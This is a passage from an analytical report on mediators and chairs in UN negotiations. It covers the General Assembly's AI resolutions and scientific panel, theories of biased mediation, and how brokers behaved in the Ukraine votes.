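Blavoukos and Bourantonis asked whether a chair can still pursue its own preferences when an issue is very important and divisive. They expected not, because suspicious delegations would watch the chair closely and resist any attempt to steer. They compared four UN negotiations in which the chair, a national diplomat, openly tried to influence the result.

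Two of the cases, Engo's failed seabed draft and a 1997 plan to enlarge the Security Council, fitted their prediction. The Malaysian diplomat Razali Ismail put forward the 1997 plan as chair of a working group that operated by consensus, after meeting 165 of the UN's 185 members. The plan would have let the Assembly settle the formula and choose the new permanent members by simple majority, and delayed the two-thirds vote required by the UN Charter until the last stage. Many developing countries objected that Razali was presenting his own proposal as the agreed middle ground, and the plan failed.

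In the other two cases the chair prevailed. In 1974 the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that apartheid South Africa could no longer take part in its work. Western governments challenged the ruling, but the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired an 18-nation disarmament committee from 1962 to 1968 and steered it from general disarmament towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They got the Assembly to set a deadline of 15 March 1968, presented drafts for other members to accept or reject, and made some concessions at the end.

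The prediction therefore held in only half the cases. Blavoukos and Bourantonis attribute the exceptions to voting rules and political support. Bouteflika needed only a majority, which he had. The two superpowers needed unanimity, which should have restrained them, but few members wanted to defy both at once. The earlier *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2011) has a fuller list of what gives a chair room to act: a broad mandate, private information, political support, easy decision rules and loose oversight.

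A Swiss or Singaporean chair of AI talks would have much less freedom than the two superpowers did. It would need consensus, have no bloc large enough to protect it, and face two governments watching for bias. Lauber and Gafoor did well under similar limits, probably because they kept to what delegations would accept, whereas Engo and Razali tried to lead delegations toward outcomes that many of them did not want.

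The study measures whether chairs got the outcomes they preferred, not whether the parties reached an agreement. A chair who gave up their preference to save the talks would therefore count as a failure, even if the talks produced an agreement.

### Why successful brokers are easy to overrate

Blavoukos and Bourantonis acknowledge that their choice of cases is biased, because they looked for chairs whose interventions had alarmed the parties, which would have excluded chairs who steered quietly. The wider literature has a similar problem, because brokers do not choose their negotiations at random.

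Suppose brokers have no effect on whether negotiations succeed. Of 100 negotiations, 50 are promising and 80 per cent of those succeed, while the other 50 are poor prospects and only 10 per cent of those succeed. Brokers like to be associated with success, so they join 40 of the promising negotiations and 10 of the poor ones. The negotiations with brokers then succeed 33 times in 50 (66 per cent), and those without succeed 12 times in 50 (24 per cent). Brokers appear to nearly triple the chance of agreement, but only because they joined more of the promising negotiations.

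The bias can also make brokers look worse than they are. Facilitators tend to get the large or contentious texts, and parties may ask for help only once they are stuck, so brokers may get more than their share of hard cases. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger at the UN.

Successes also leave better records. Scholars stay interested in the people who drafted a treaty article, and those people have good reason to describe their part in it. A small group that meets privately and achieves nothing may leave no record. All four of the main cases here ended with an adopted text, so they cannot show how often brokers fail.

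Comparisons within one negotiation are more informative, because the parties and the subject stay roughly the same. The best is between Evensen's two texts, and it suggests that the drafter's cooperation mattered more than the broker's skill. The cyber talks provide a weaker comparison. Experts failed in 2017 and negotiators succeeded in 2021 on much the same subject, but by then there was also an extra forum, different chairs and a new American president, and we can't separate the effects of these changes.

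### Speed in small groups and acceptance by those left out

Small groups are attractive partly because they save time. One round of five-minute statements, without replies, takes a little over three hours with 40 delegates, roughly the length of one UN meeting, and 16 hours with 193.

States left out of informal groups can still reject the result. At the law of the sea conference, the 49 landlocked and disadvantaged states had close to the one-third of votes needed to block a treaty. Treves writes that delegations outside the restricted groups had concerns but generally accepted the method, because every text had to go back to the full membership. They could still seek changes there, but the burden was on them to change wording that others had already settled.

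A group's membership matters more than its size, as Whitfield also found in peacemaking. In 1976 Satya Nandan of Fiji chaired a group of 21 on landlocked states' access to fish, about half as large as Evensen's group. It took up the dispute between landlocked and coastal states directly, and the landlocked states considered his text a workable basis for negotiation even though it gave them less than they wanted. Coastal states rejected it, and the conference took several more sessions to settle the matter. Addressing the landlocked states' objections took longer than leaving them out of the draft, but the treaty recognised a right that Evensen's draft had omitted.

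On a technical subject such as AI incident reporting, a group of 15 or 20 countries could probably write a usable report form within months. The group would need to include the United States, China and some countries that use frontier models but don't build them. It could then let other states propose changes before asking anyone to adopt the form.

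## How the General Assembly negotiated its AI resolutions

The General Assembly has also negotiated on AI directly, and three of its resolutions are the closest evidence of what brokers can do in AI negotiations. The United States led the first in March 2024, and China led the second that July. Costa Rica and Spain facilitated seven months of talks on the third, which set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in August 2025. They published their successive drafts, so outsiders can see which disputes they settled and which they left out of the text.

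### An American resolution and a Chinese one

American diplomats drafted resolution 78/265, the Assembly's first on AI. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors, and China was one of them. In July, the United States in turn joined more than 140 countries in co-sponsoring China's resolution, 78/311. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

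In the American text, governments promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and encouraged testing for risks before systems go into use. They also urged one another to help developing countries get fair access to the technology, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Chinese text is mostly about helping developing countries get this access. It calls for a non-discriminatory business environment but does not mention American limits on chip exports. Neither resolution covers military AI, sets up a new body, defines a capability threshold or obliges anyone to run a test.

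No third state is known to have relayed wording between the United States and China. Morocco helped the United States with its text, and the two then started a group of friends on AI and development. China started another with Zambia, on capacity-building. Each group promotes the agenda of the major power that founded it, so neither works as a contact group between the two powers.

This counts somewhat in favour of direct talks, since each rival won the other's support without a go-between. But supporting the other's text required little of either country. The United States could endorse training for poorer countries without selling China any chips, and endorsing safe AI did not oblige China to open its laboratories to inspection.

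### The Global Digital Compact and the American objection

The United States did not want its resolution to lead to new UN institutions. In March 2024 an expert group that Secretary-General Guterres had appointed proposed several, including a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of new risks, a yearly high-level meeting on AI governance, and a fund that would start with 10 billion dollars. In April the United States sent other governments a confidential paper, which Lynch obtained for the news site Devex. The paper called any proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. American officials argued that existing agencies could do much of the work, and that a panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions. They also warned governments not to treat resolution 78/265 as a call for new agencies.

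Five months later the United States accepted an international scientific panel on AI. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, committed governments to create the panel and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Sweden and Zambia had facilitated the talks. The Dialogue would meet alongside existing UN conferences, which partly addressed the American complaint about duplication. An early draft had cut the fund to 100 million dollars, and in the final text governments only asked Guterres to report on voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity-building.

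A facilitator can often meet the objection that a proposal is "premature" by postponing the details. The Compact left the panel's workings and membership to a separate negotiation, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. It is hard to tell whether Sweden and Zambia persuaded American officials, or whether American diplomats decided that the panel was not worth contesting at the end of a much larger negotiation.

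In the Compact, governments also call on technical standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, among other aims. The Assembly did not propose to write any standards itself.

### Choosing the experts

The Assembly's president asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to run the separate negotiation, which produced resolution 79/325. The UN's library entry for the draft, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists the president as its submitter. Some accounts get the resolution's origin wrong. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* describes it as sponsored by the United States with 123 co-sponsors, but those details belong to the American resolution of 2024.

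Almost every draft changed who would choose the experts, how often they would report to governments, and what text on AI governance would come next.

| Draft | Who would choose the experts | Reporting to governments | Next text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Secretary-General appoints 20 to lead; Assembly elects 40 to advise | At the yearly Dialogue | A summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs |
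| First revision, 15 May | A separate committee of 20 picks 40 | Also twice a year to a new Assembly body | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40; Assembly appoints them | Also once a year to the Assembly | A chapter in the Compact's review |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two per nationality | Up to twice a year | A separate resolution before the review |
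| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | Up to twice a year | A declaration that companies and others could endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Up to twice a year | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Governments disagreed about what independence meant for the panel's experts. The European Union wanted scientists who answered to no government. According to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), Iran said the selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and others quietly agreed. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who now co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly that independence was contentious because developing countries know what it is to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

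The facilitators first tried giving each camp its own committee. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, shows that a committee of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General would have controlled everything the panel produced, while a committee of 40 elected by governments would only have contributed. Governments that wanted control over the science could easily see that theirs was the weaker committee.

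In May the facilitators merged the two committees into a single panel of 40, and the argument shifted to who would choose its members. Under the plan described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, governments would nominate and elect half of an appointment committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. A new "Plenary on AI", a permanent offshoot of the Assembly, would hold the election and question the panel twice a year. Both the appointment committee and the Plenary were dropped within three weeks.

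The compromise that lasted appeared in June, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the 40 seats, and the Assembly would appoint them. Governments can therefore reject the list but cannot choose among candidates. The final text requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to the people whom governments nominate, but he does not have to accept them. This arrangement resolved the dispute because it gave each camp a real part in the decision.

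At first nobody seemed pleased with the draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online, called the second revision a clear regression because it gave governments too much control. The G77 and China said they could not support the draft. They wanted more help for developing countries and thought governments should lead.

The facilitators responded with a third revision, which the United Nations published less than three weeks after the second and which addressed concerns on each side. For developing countries short of AI skills and equipment, it included a full clause on training, access to AI and powerful computers, where the second revision had mentioned only "capacity gaps". It also added open-source models to the Dialogue's topics. For those worried about independence, it required experts to disclose conflicts of interest,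 which the facilitators had earlier only encouraged, and barred UN employees from the panel.

Governments also got more chances to question the panel, but no power to approve its reports. The panel is therefore freer than the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where governments must approve the main summary line by line before publication.

### What the facilitators left out

On several other subjects, the facilitators reached agreement by having the text cover less. The clearest case is military AI. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), did not restrict its scope to civilian uses. The second revision described the Compact as covering only the non-military domain. In the third, the facilitators wrote that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. In the fourth, they applied the same limit to everything the panel and the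 Dialogue do, and the final text kept it.

The Assembly discusses military AI separately. In December 2024 it adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution, which excludes civilian AI in the same way. On paper, the two processes together cover all AI.

Many frontier models, however, have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds security holes in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that the exclusion of military uses leaves it unclear how the new bodies should treat such technology. The exclusion probably made agreement much easier, since militaries did not have to worry about the panel's questions. It also prevents the panel from addressing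 some of the topics the United States and China most want to discuss, such as human control of military systems.

Money was another subject the facilitators mostly avoided. The outline provided for a secretariat within the UN for both bodies, and the zero draft named the three UN offices that would provide staff. From the second revision onwards, the Secretary-General was to find support within existing resources, and the text encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. The third revision added that donations must be public. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) point out that the UN's digital technology office, which supports both bodies, had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Manger handles UN work on AI at the German foreign office but wrote in a personal capacity.

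No government had to vote for a new budget, but the panel still needs money, and technology companies are among the likely donors. If the panel depends on their money, it will find it harder to convince people that it is independent of them, though publishing the donations helps a little.

The facilitators also narrowed the panel's job. In February they wanted it to look ahead, give early warnings about fast-changing technology and start its own research on gaps in capacity. Under the final text, it synthesises existing research in one yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can still warn governments about urgent issues by publishing shorter briefs when it sees a need. But it cannot require developers to show it unreleased models or tell governments what to do.

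### The last five weeks

On 17 July the facilitators circulated the fourth revision under a silence procedure that ended at 1 p.m. the next day. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they trusted that governments would support the final draft.

Someone almost certainly objected to the draft of 17 July, or made it clear that they would. A fifth revision, dated 1 August, is attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), and the Assembly's final text differs from the July draft. The public documents do not identify anyone who objected.

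CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* says the plan for a separate resolution on AI governance had been contentious. In the fourth revision, the facilitators replaced it with negotiations on a declaration. The final text calls only for "consultations to agree on common understandings" and doesn't specify what form the result should take. A government that disliked global rules on AI would have wanted that change. The United States fits that description, but other governments might too.

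Two other changes helped governments that wanted more say over the panel. The fourth revision, as the United Nations published it, had dropped the reference to governments' own nominations and limited experts by affiliation instead of nationality. The final text restored both the reference to nominations and the nationality limit. This looks like a package deal in which one side got a weaker promise about future rules and the other got more influence over who sat on the panel, but without the private messages that is only a reasonable guess.

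The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus showed that the UN was still relevant. The American delegation did not ask for a vote, although it was willing to stand alone on another text that morning. It forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

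Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* says the two ambassadors' leadership was key to the consensus. The ministry has an interest in praising its own ambassador, but the drafts partly support the claim. The facilitators quickly dropped ideas that failed, and found a way of choosing the panel that neither camp had been able to impose. Their task was also much easier because governments had already agreed in the Compact to create the panel and the Dialogue, so the facilitators never had to persuade an unwilling power to accept the principle.

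### The vote on the panel's members

The consensus lasted less than six months. More than 2,600 people applied through Guterres's open call. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, and Guterres sent the Assembly 40 names. In February 2026 the United States opposed the list. The reported vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. If that count is right, 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

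Inquirer Plus quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of panel members had not been transparent. That complaint has some force, since UN officials had cut 2,600 candidates to 40 and governments could only accept or reject the result, but the United States had let that procedure pass in August. Her first complaint is weaker, because the panel has no authority over AI.

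Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the difference. American policy on the UN and AI may have hardened in between. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Alternatively, the administration may never have liked the resolution but thought an abstract text was not worth opposing, whereas a list of names was about to become a working institution. In either case, the United States' silence in August did not mean that it supported the resolution.

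The panel went ahead despite the vote because, as with the tax convention, a majority was enough to start the work. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so two Americans could join over their government's objection, and they don't need the US government's permission to summarise published research.

### The panel's report and the Geneva Dialogue

The panel chose Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. Its members come from 33 countries, including Russia, Burkina Faso and South Korea. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from the economy to child safety, and met in Madrid in April. They had a preliminary report by June and published it on 1 July 2026. The first full report is due in 2027.

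Ressa and Bengio described the work to governments on 19 June at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026, automatic transcript). Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that on most issues scientists from every region had agreed remarkably easily. She added that when 40 people have to accept a finding, they move towards the centre, so readers should take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

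She has an obvious interest in saying that the panel works well. Still, if experts from rival countries can agree on what a test of a model shows, a broker has much less to argue about afterwards. But countries can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do, and the panel isn't allowed to recommend a policy.

Governments' questions that day continued the argument of 2025. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked about finance, technology transfer and "concrete and actionable recommendations", which would be hard to provide in a non-prescriptive report. The European Union asked how the panel handled experts with ties to technology companies, and suggested briefs on cybersecurity and on misuse by non-state actors. The panel is limited to civilian AI, but one of its working groups already deals with security. Bengio asked for money because the panel needs donors to meet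 in person again.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Delegates discussed the panel's findings under four themes. According to eTrade for all, Guterres highlighted the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over it, and how persuasive AI-made falsehoods had become. The panel had also reported that there was no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, and that most AI governance was voluntary and happened inside companies.

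Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main result as a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts to govern AI without creating a world regulator. Smaller coalitions could then agree on common methods in one area and offer them to everyone else. Chatham House thinks this would most help countries outside the US-China rivalry, and says the proposal cannot bind either power.

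The American and Chinese delegations' actions in Geneva are less clear. They had nothing to accept or refuse, because a Dialogue produces only a summary that the co-chairs write. Unlike Jürg Lauber's summary in the cyber talks, the Geneva summary did not accompany an agreed report.

### How far the Assembly has got on safety standards

Resolution 79/325 lists safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of seven topics for an annual meeting of at most two days. It does not specify what developers should test for, which results are dangerous or whom they should tell. The Assembly's strongest language on testing is still in the American resolution of March 2024, which encouraged it in general terms. Since then, governments have agreed on who should study the risks and where to discuss them, but have added almost nothing on what anyone should do about them.

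Costa Rica has come closest to making a proposal, suggesting in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning enough common ground for their different rules to work together. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk, incident reports that other countries can use, and ways of evaluating models in several languages. The idea includes no inspectorate and no limit on what developers may build, probably because Costa Rica had just spent seven months learning what other governments would refuse.

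The Assembly's next fixed opportunity is the 2027 Dialogue in New York. Its co-chairs must consult governments on common understandings about priorities for AI governance in time for the Compact's review. It is unclear whether the Assembly session that opened in September 2026 will produce anything on frontier AI before then.

A shared form for incident reports would be a good subject for those consultations. The co-chairs would need to find out privately whether the United States would oppose such a form if it came from the UN. If so, they could still win a vote, as the supporters of the panel did, but the laboratories with the most serious incidents to report would not be required to fill it in.

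## When intermediaries withdraw from a process they see as partisan

If the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue won a vote on an incident form over American objections, they could also lose some of the governments acting as intermediaries. A government on good terms with both Washington and Beijing has to be careful about joining anything that either regards as the other's project.

People have long disagreed about whether a broker has to be neutral. If it does, it should avoid any partisan process, meaning one that some parties or onlookers believe is designed to serve one camp. But if parties will listen to a broker with known sympathies, it can stay in many such processes and try to improve them.

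### Four ways to step back

People use "withdrawal" for at least four different acts. A government can refuse to attend a meeting, which leaves it free to mediate somewhere else. It can attend but abstain, either in a vote or by declining to sign the final text. If it has been carrying messages between enemies, it can stop. Or it can start a rival process with its own guests and draft.

Abstention is the hardest of these to interpret, because the state may dislike the text, want to protect its relations with one of the parties, or have no instructions. A state that abstains may still be useful as a broker. India abstained on the main General Assembly resolutions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in the summer of 2024 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited both Moscow and Kyiv. A rival process tends to do more lasting damage, because the parties can then choose the forum that suits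 them and its founders have their prestige to protect.

### Why parties may believe a biased broker

*International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) drew on eight cases and found that parties accept a mediator when they think it can produce an attractive outcome, whether or not it is impartial. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 although Moscow was close to India. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iranian hostage crisis because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. Closeness to one side helps only if the mediator can get that side to accept a deal.

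On this account, mediators also act in their own interest. Algeria seems to have hoped that American goodwill would help it in its dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara. Small and medium-sized states have few other ways to raise their standing, and mediating can let them avoid taking sides when a stronger ally presses them to.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, goes further and argues that a mediator has to be biased for one task, which is warning a party that its opponent will fight or walk out unless given a concession.

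During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri dismissed it. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to say this even if the British were bluffing. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. A Russian source later said the Russians had told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milošević believed the Russians because they were on his side and had no reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve. He notes, however, that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the invasion threat mattered.

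A neutral mediator who only wants peace has much the same problem as Haig, but with both sides, because such a mediator always gains by telling each side that the other will not budge.

A simplified version of Kydd's model, with illustrative numbers, shows how this works. In the earlier example of two states negotiating over disclosure, State A can hold out for 70 or settle for 50. Its minimum is 40, so a breakdown would leave it 10 points worse off than settling. A does not know whether B is flexible and would accept 70, or firm and would walk out at anything above 50. A broker has made its own inquiries. B is 80 per cent likely to be flexible if they suggest it is flexible, and 20 per cent likely if they suggest it is firm. If A trusts the broker, it will hold out when told that B is flexible and settle when told that B is firm.

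Let $h$ be the chance that B is flexible, $d$ the 20 points at stake, $c$ the broker's own cost from a breakdown (10), and $b$ the value the broker puts on each extra point of disclosure. The broker wants A to hold out only if

$$h\,b\,d > (1-h)\,c$$

A neutral broker ($b = 0$) gains nothing from a higher figure and dislikes any risk of a breakdown, so it tells A that B is firm even when its inquiries suggest the opposite. Because A can work this out, it will ignore the advice.

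A broker that leans towards A might value each point at 0.5. When B looks flexible, holding out is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the broker, so it tells A to hold out. When B looks firm, holding out is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so it tells A to settle. A can believe the broker in both cases, provided the bias is not too strong. A broker that valued each point at more than 2 would tell A to hold out even when B looked firm.

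By this logic, if Britain warns that China is about to walk out, American officials should take it more seriously than the same warning from Switzerland. Chinese officials would need to hear the equivalent warning about the United States from a government friendly to Beijing. Two brokers, each trusted in one capital, might therefore be better at giving these warnings than a single neutral one.

### Where the theory stops

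Kydd's model covers only what a mediator tells one party about the other's resolve, and leaves out drafting, hosting and most of brokers' other work. The mediator also has to know something that the party doesn't, and friends of one side are often poorly informed about the other. The mediator cannot simply ask the other side, because a government that would bluff to its opponent will bluff to the mediator too. Tallberg's account of brokerage depends on parties revealing their limits in confidence, so the two theories differ on how much a mediator can learn.

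Bias looks much less useful for building trust. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that in a single round of talks, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective at persuading two parties to cooperate, and so is one that cares only about cooperation. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold moderate views on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict, though a wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. This may be the more relevant result for frontier AI, because Washington and Beijing mostly need to know whether the other will keep its word, and a close ally of one is badly placed to vouch for it to the other.

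Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. If so, having many volunteers is not very reassuring. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias can make a mediator credible but suggest other sources of credibility. A democratic government, for example, has more to lose by deceiving the parties because its own press may find out.

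Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for both a mediator's past ties and its present behaviour. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, adopts a distinction between the two. Past ties can help, but the parties still expect the mediator to carry messages honestly and look for a balanced deal.

Zartman's examples are mostly failures. In Cyprus, Turkey thought the European Union favoured the Greek side and expected it to secure Greek Cypriot agreement, but the EU had already promised Cyprus membership without conditions and had nothing left to offer. In Sri Lanka, Norway worried so much about seeming impartial that each side in turn accused it of partiality. Over the Falklands, neutral Switzerland made no progress, and Argentina's new democratic government turned to the United States because it was close to Britain. The Falklands case is a reason to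 doubt that Swiss neutrality will help much at the 2027 AI summit.

Even a broker with useful sympathies has to look honest in the talks. Joining a partisan process can undermine that impression, because both sides may take its attendance as evidence of how it will behave.

### When a broker does better to leave

Suppose a broker would gain 100 from a successful deal, which has a 30 per cent chance, and would lose 20 in reputation by taking part, whether or not the talks succeed. Its expected gain from a deal is 30, which exceeds the loss by 10, so it stays. Then one of the main parties announces a boycott, and the chance of a deal falls to 10 per cent. The expected gain is now 10, which is less than the loss, so the broker leaves. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a government's reputation as a broker is worth.

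The broker in this example leaves because the boycott has pushed the chance of success below the 20 per cent it needs. It has not changed its mind about the text or about who is right.

Leaving can also harm the broker. If it would lose 15 by walking out and offending the host, it would stay even at 10 per cent, because staying would lose it only 10. A broker that stays for this reason might not try very hard.

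One broker's departure can also lead others to leave. Suppose three brokers would each gain 100 from a deal, but would lose 28, 24 and 18 respectively by taking part, whether or not a deal is reached. If the chance of a deal is 30 per cent, each has an expected gain of 30, so they all stay. If the chance falls to 27 per cent, the first broker leaves. If each departure then lowers the chance by another 5 points, it falls to 22 per cent, which leads the second to leave, and then to 17 per cent, which leads the third to leave. An initial drop of three points is therefore enough to make all three withdraw.

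The parties have some control over how much a mediator's reputation suffers. Zartman and Touval observe that a party that wants better terms can label a mediator the other side's tool, and that mediators usually fear failure more than the parties do. A government that wants to wreck a negotiation may therefore find it easier to embarrass the brokers than to attack the draft.

### Two humanitarian texts on Ukraine

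After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, France and Mexico drafted a Security Council resolution on the humanitarian crisis, leaving out Russia's name in the hope of finding common ground with Moscow. The United States and Britain blocked the text because it did not blame Russia, according to Crisis Group's *Maintaining a Coalition in Support of Ukraine at the UN* (2022). In mid-March, France and Mexico took their effort to the General Assembly, where Ukraine insisted on condemning Russia. Two dozen states from every region tabled the final draft, but Ukraine itself introduced it, and the text now represented one side instead of bridging the two.

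On 21 March South Africa put forward a rival draft. It called on all parties to stop fighting and did not mention the invasion, but reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognised borders. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *Speakers Discuss Two Competing Draft Resolutions on Humanitarian Situation in Ukraine*, reports that South Africa's representative said the Assembly needed consensus on humanitarian aid and should discuss the politics of the war elsewhere. Mexico's delegate said that two weeks of open consultations had shown the Council would not agree.

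The Assembly adopted the Ukrainian text on 24 March by 140 votes to 5, with 38 abstentions. Otazu, reporting for the news agency EFE, lists South Africa, China, India and Iran among the abstainers. Under the Assembly's rules, members can decide after each vote whether to take up the next proposal on the same question, and Ukraine asked them not to take up South Africa's draft. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2022) reports that 67 states opposed voting on the draft, 50 were in favour and 36 abstained.

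A significant number of EU members had wanted to abstain, and if 18 of the 27 had abstained, the Assembly would have voted on the draft. Crisis Group thinks the draft would then most probably have passed, leaving UN officials to reconcile two resolutions on the same emergency.

South Africa stated on record that its motive was humanitarian. Its officials also complained that Western diplomats had been high-handed and refused to negotiate properly. The claim that South Africa meant to help Russia is an inference. Russia's ambassador encouraged that inference by telling a meeting of non-aligned states that his government approved of 97 per cent of the draft. His remark is good evidence that Russia liked the text but weak evidence of why South Africa wrote it. The remark probably harmed the draft, because it is much harder to win support for a compromise once one side has publicly praised it.

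South Africa had also done little groundwork. It gathered fewer than ten co-sponsors, while the EU lobbied in New York and in capitals for the other text. The two governments disagree about whether South Africa warned Ukraine beforehand. A broker who had tested the idea privately with both sides would have known within a day that Ukraine would refuse it.

### What the abstentions followed

| Date | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstained |
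|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Demanded that Russia withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 24 March 2022 | Demanded protection for civilians and blamed Russia | 140 | 5 | 38 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejected Russia's annexations | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| 23 February 2023 | Called for a just and lasting peace | 141 | 7 | 32 |
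| 24 February 2025 | Adopted Ukraine's text on the third anniversary | 93 | 18 | 65 |

Abstentions jumped when the Assembly moved from stating a principle to imposing a penalty and fell back when it returned to principles, rather than rising steadily as the war went on. Crisis Group had warned in March 2022 that states willing to condemn Russia might refuse to punish it. The last vote differs from the others because the United States, until then Ukraine's most powerful supporter, voted against the text along with Russia. Most governments never explain an abstention, so their motives here are mainly inferred from the voting pattern.

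Brazil influenced the February 2023 UN resolution by staying in the process. It persuaded Ukraine and its allies to include a call for a "cessation of hostilities", then voted in favour. Crisis Group's *The Global South and the Ukraine War at the UN* (2023) notes that the phrase can be read in several ways. Brazil's ambassador took it to mean an end to violence without preconditions, while European diplomats thought it required Russia to give up the war for good. Nigeria objected to a paragraph on holding Russia accountable but still voted yes. Brazil was also suggesting a contact group that might include China, India and Indonesia, though it offered few details and did not ask the UN to endorse the idea.

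### A peace summit without Russia

In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a summit on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. It did not invite Russia, which had already said it was not interested. China stayed away, saying that both sides needed to recognize a peace conference and participate in it equally.

About 90 countries came, and most signed a final text on nuclear safety, food exports and the return of prisoners and deported children. India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, and Brazil came only as an observer. Several of these governments had offered to mediate or had arranged prisoner exchanges.

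The reason India's delegate gave was that only options acceptable to both sides could lead to a lasting peace. India was also buying large amounts of Russian oil, and a wish not to offend Moscow may have mattered just as much, but that motive is inferred. The illustrative sum would give the same decision under either motive, because the summit had little chance of ending the war with Russia absent and signing would have had some disadvantage for India.

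Later events weaken the idea that signing ruins a broker. Türkiye signed, though its foreign minister said the summit would have achieved more with Russia present, and Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul in 2025. The Emirates did not sign and continued to arrange prisoner exchanges. Moscow seems to have cared more about what each government could do for it than about who had signed.

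China and Brazil meanwhile built their own process. In May 2024, before the Swiss summit, they called for a conference that both Russia and Ukraine would recognise. That September they launched the Friends for Peace group at the UN in New York, and 17 countries attended its first meeting. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had already attacked their plan in the General Assembly, telling its backers that they would not increase their power at Ukraine's expense.

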